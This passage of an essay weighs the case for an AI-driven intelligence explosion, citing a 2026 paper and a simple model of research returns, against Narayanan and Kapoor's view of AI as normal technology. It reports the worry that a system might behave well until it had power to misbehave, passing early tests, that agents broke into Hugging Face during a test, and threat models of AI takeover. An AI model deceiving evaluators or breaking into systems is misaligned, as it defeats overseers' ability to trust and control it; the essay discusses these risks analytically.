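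Collier called the intelligence explosion the most controversial premise among people worried about AI. A year later, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argued in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that governments should prepare for one. The 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. HotNews.ro notes in *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* that LeCun didn't take part.

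Their argument relies on AI doing research that leads to better AI, not on an AI directly modifying itself. Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced models today. Because companies can copy AI systems, fully automating this work could add the equivalent of millions more.

Whether this feedback speeds up or fizzles out depends on how much progress extra research buys. The paper calls this the return to research effort, or *r*. 董, in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese summary of the paper, says that the central estimates from past data on three areas of AI research run from about 1.2 to 1.9, and that the feedback accelerates if *r* is above 1. A simple model shows why. Suppose that doubling the total research done so far doubles AI's capability *r* times, and that AI does all the research at a rate proportional to its capability. Each doubling of capability then takes

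2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. If it is 1.9, each takes about 28% less. But if *r* were 0.8, each doubling would take about 19% longer, and progress would gradually slow down.

If research were fully automated and returns stayed similar to past ones, 董 reports, AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The assumption about returns is very uncertain, because past returns come from a period when the number of computers was growing along with the number of researchers. A million automated researchers sharing the same computers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Chan and colleagues accept that hardware, diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό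 έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek report on their paper.

So leading researchers now take seriously an idea that Cegłowski ridiculed, but in a milder form than MIRI's original one. They describe an industry speeding up over months or years, not one AI overpowering the world in a weekend. The company employees among them signed in a personal capacity. InfoCom lists the dangers they discuss, none of which depends on nanotechnology or mind uploading. They include AI-assisted pandemics, attacks on infrastructure, permanent loss of control over AI, and one company or country gaining a decisive advantage.

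Hinton wrote in October that the idea of such an explosion is old, but that many frontier researchers had only recently come to believe it might happen soon. This is a reason to be careful with the AI Impacts figures, because respondents gave them in 2024.

### AI as normal technology

"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known recent statement of the opposite view. They call AI normal because they expect people to remain in control of it, and expect it to change the world over decades, as businesses slowly learn how to use it and regulators learn how to make it safe. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

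Narayanan and Kapoor think people who talk about superintelligence confuse intelligence with power. They argue that humans are powerful mainly because of their tools and institutions, and that AI will improve those too. They also doubt that AI can be far better than people at everything. They predicted that it wouldn't do much better than trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance and human stubbornness set limits that more intelligence can't remove.

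The evidence on persuasion has become less favorable to them since Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was better than professional canvassers at raising donations. This doesn't refute the prediction, because giving to a good cause isn't clearly against anyone's interests. But a critic who relied on AI being no more persuasive than a skilled person would now have to explain that result.

On misaligned AI, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies won't put a system in charge of anything important until it has proved reliable at less important work. A machine that took its instructions as literally as the paperclip maximiser would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This is a good answer to fears about an overly literal AI, but a weaker one to the worry that a system might behave well only until it had enough power to misbehave, because such a system would pass the early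 tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption also covers only part of the danger. A hospital may take ten years to trust an AI with its patients, but an AI company can give a new model access to the company's own computers on the day training ends. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and no ordinary business had to adopt them first. Still, adoption matters a lot for any takeover that needs factories and robots, since other people have to build those and hand them over. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will take decades, people will have much more time to find out whether AI can be trusted with factories and robots.
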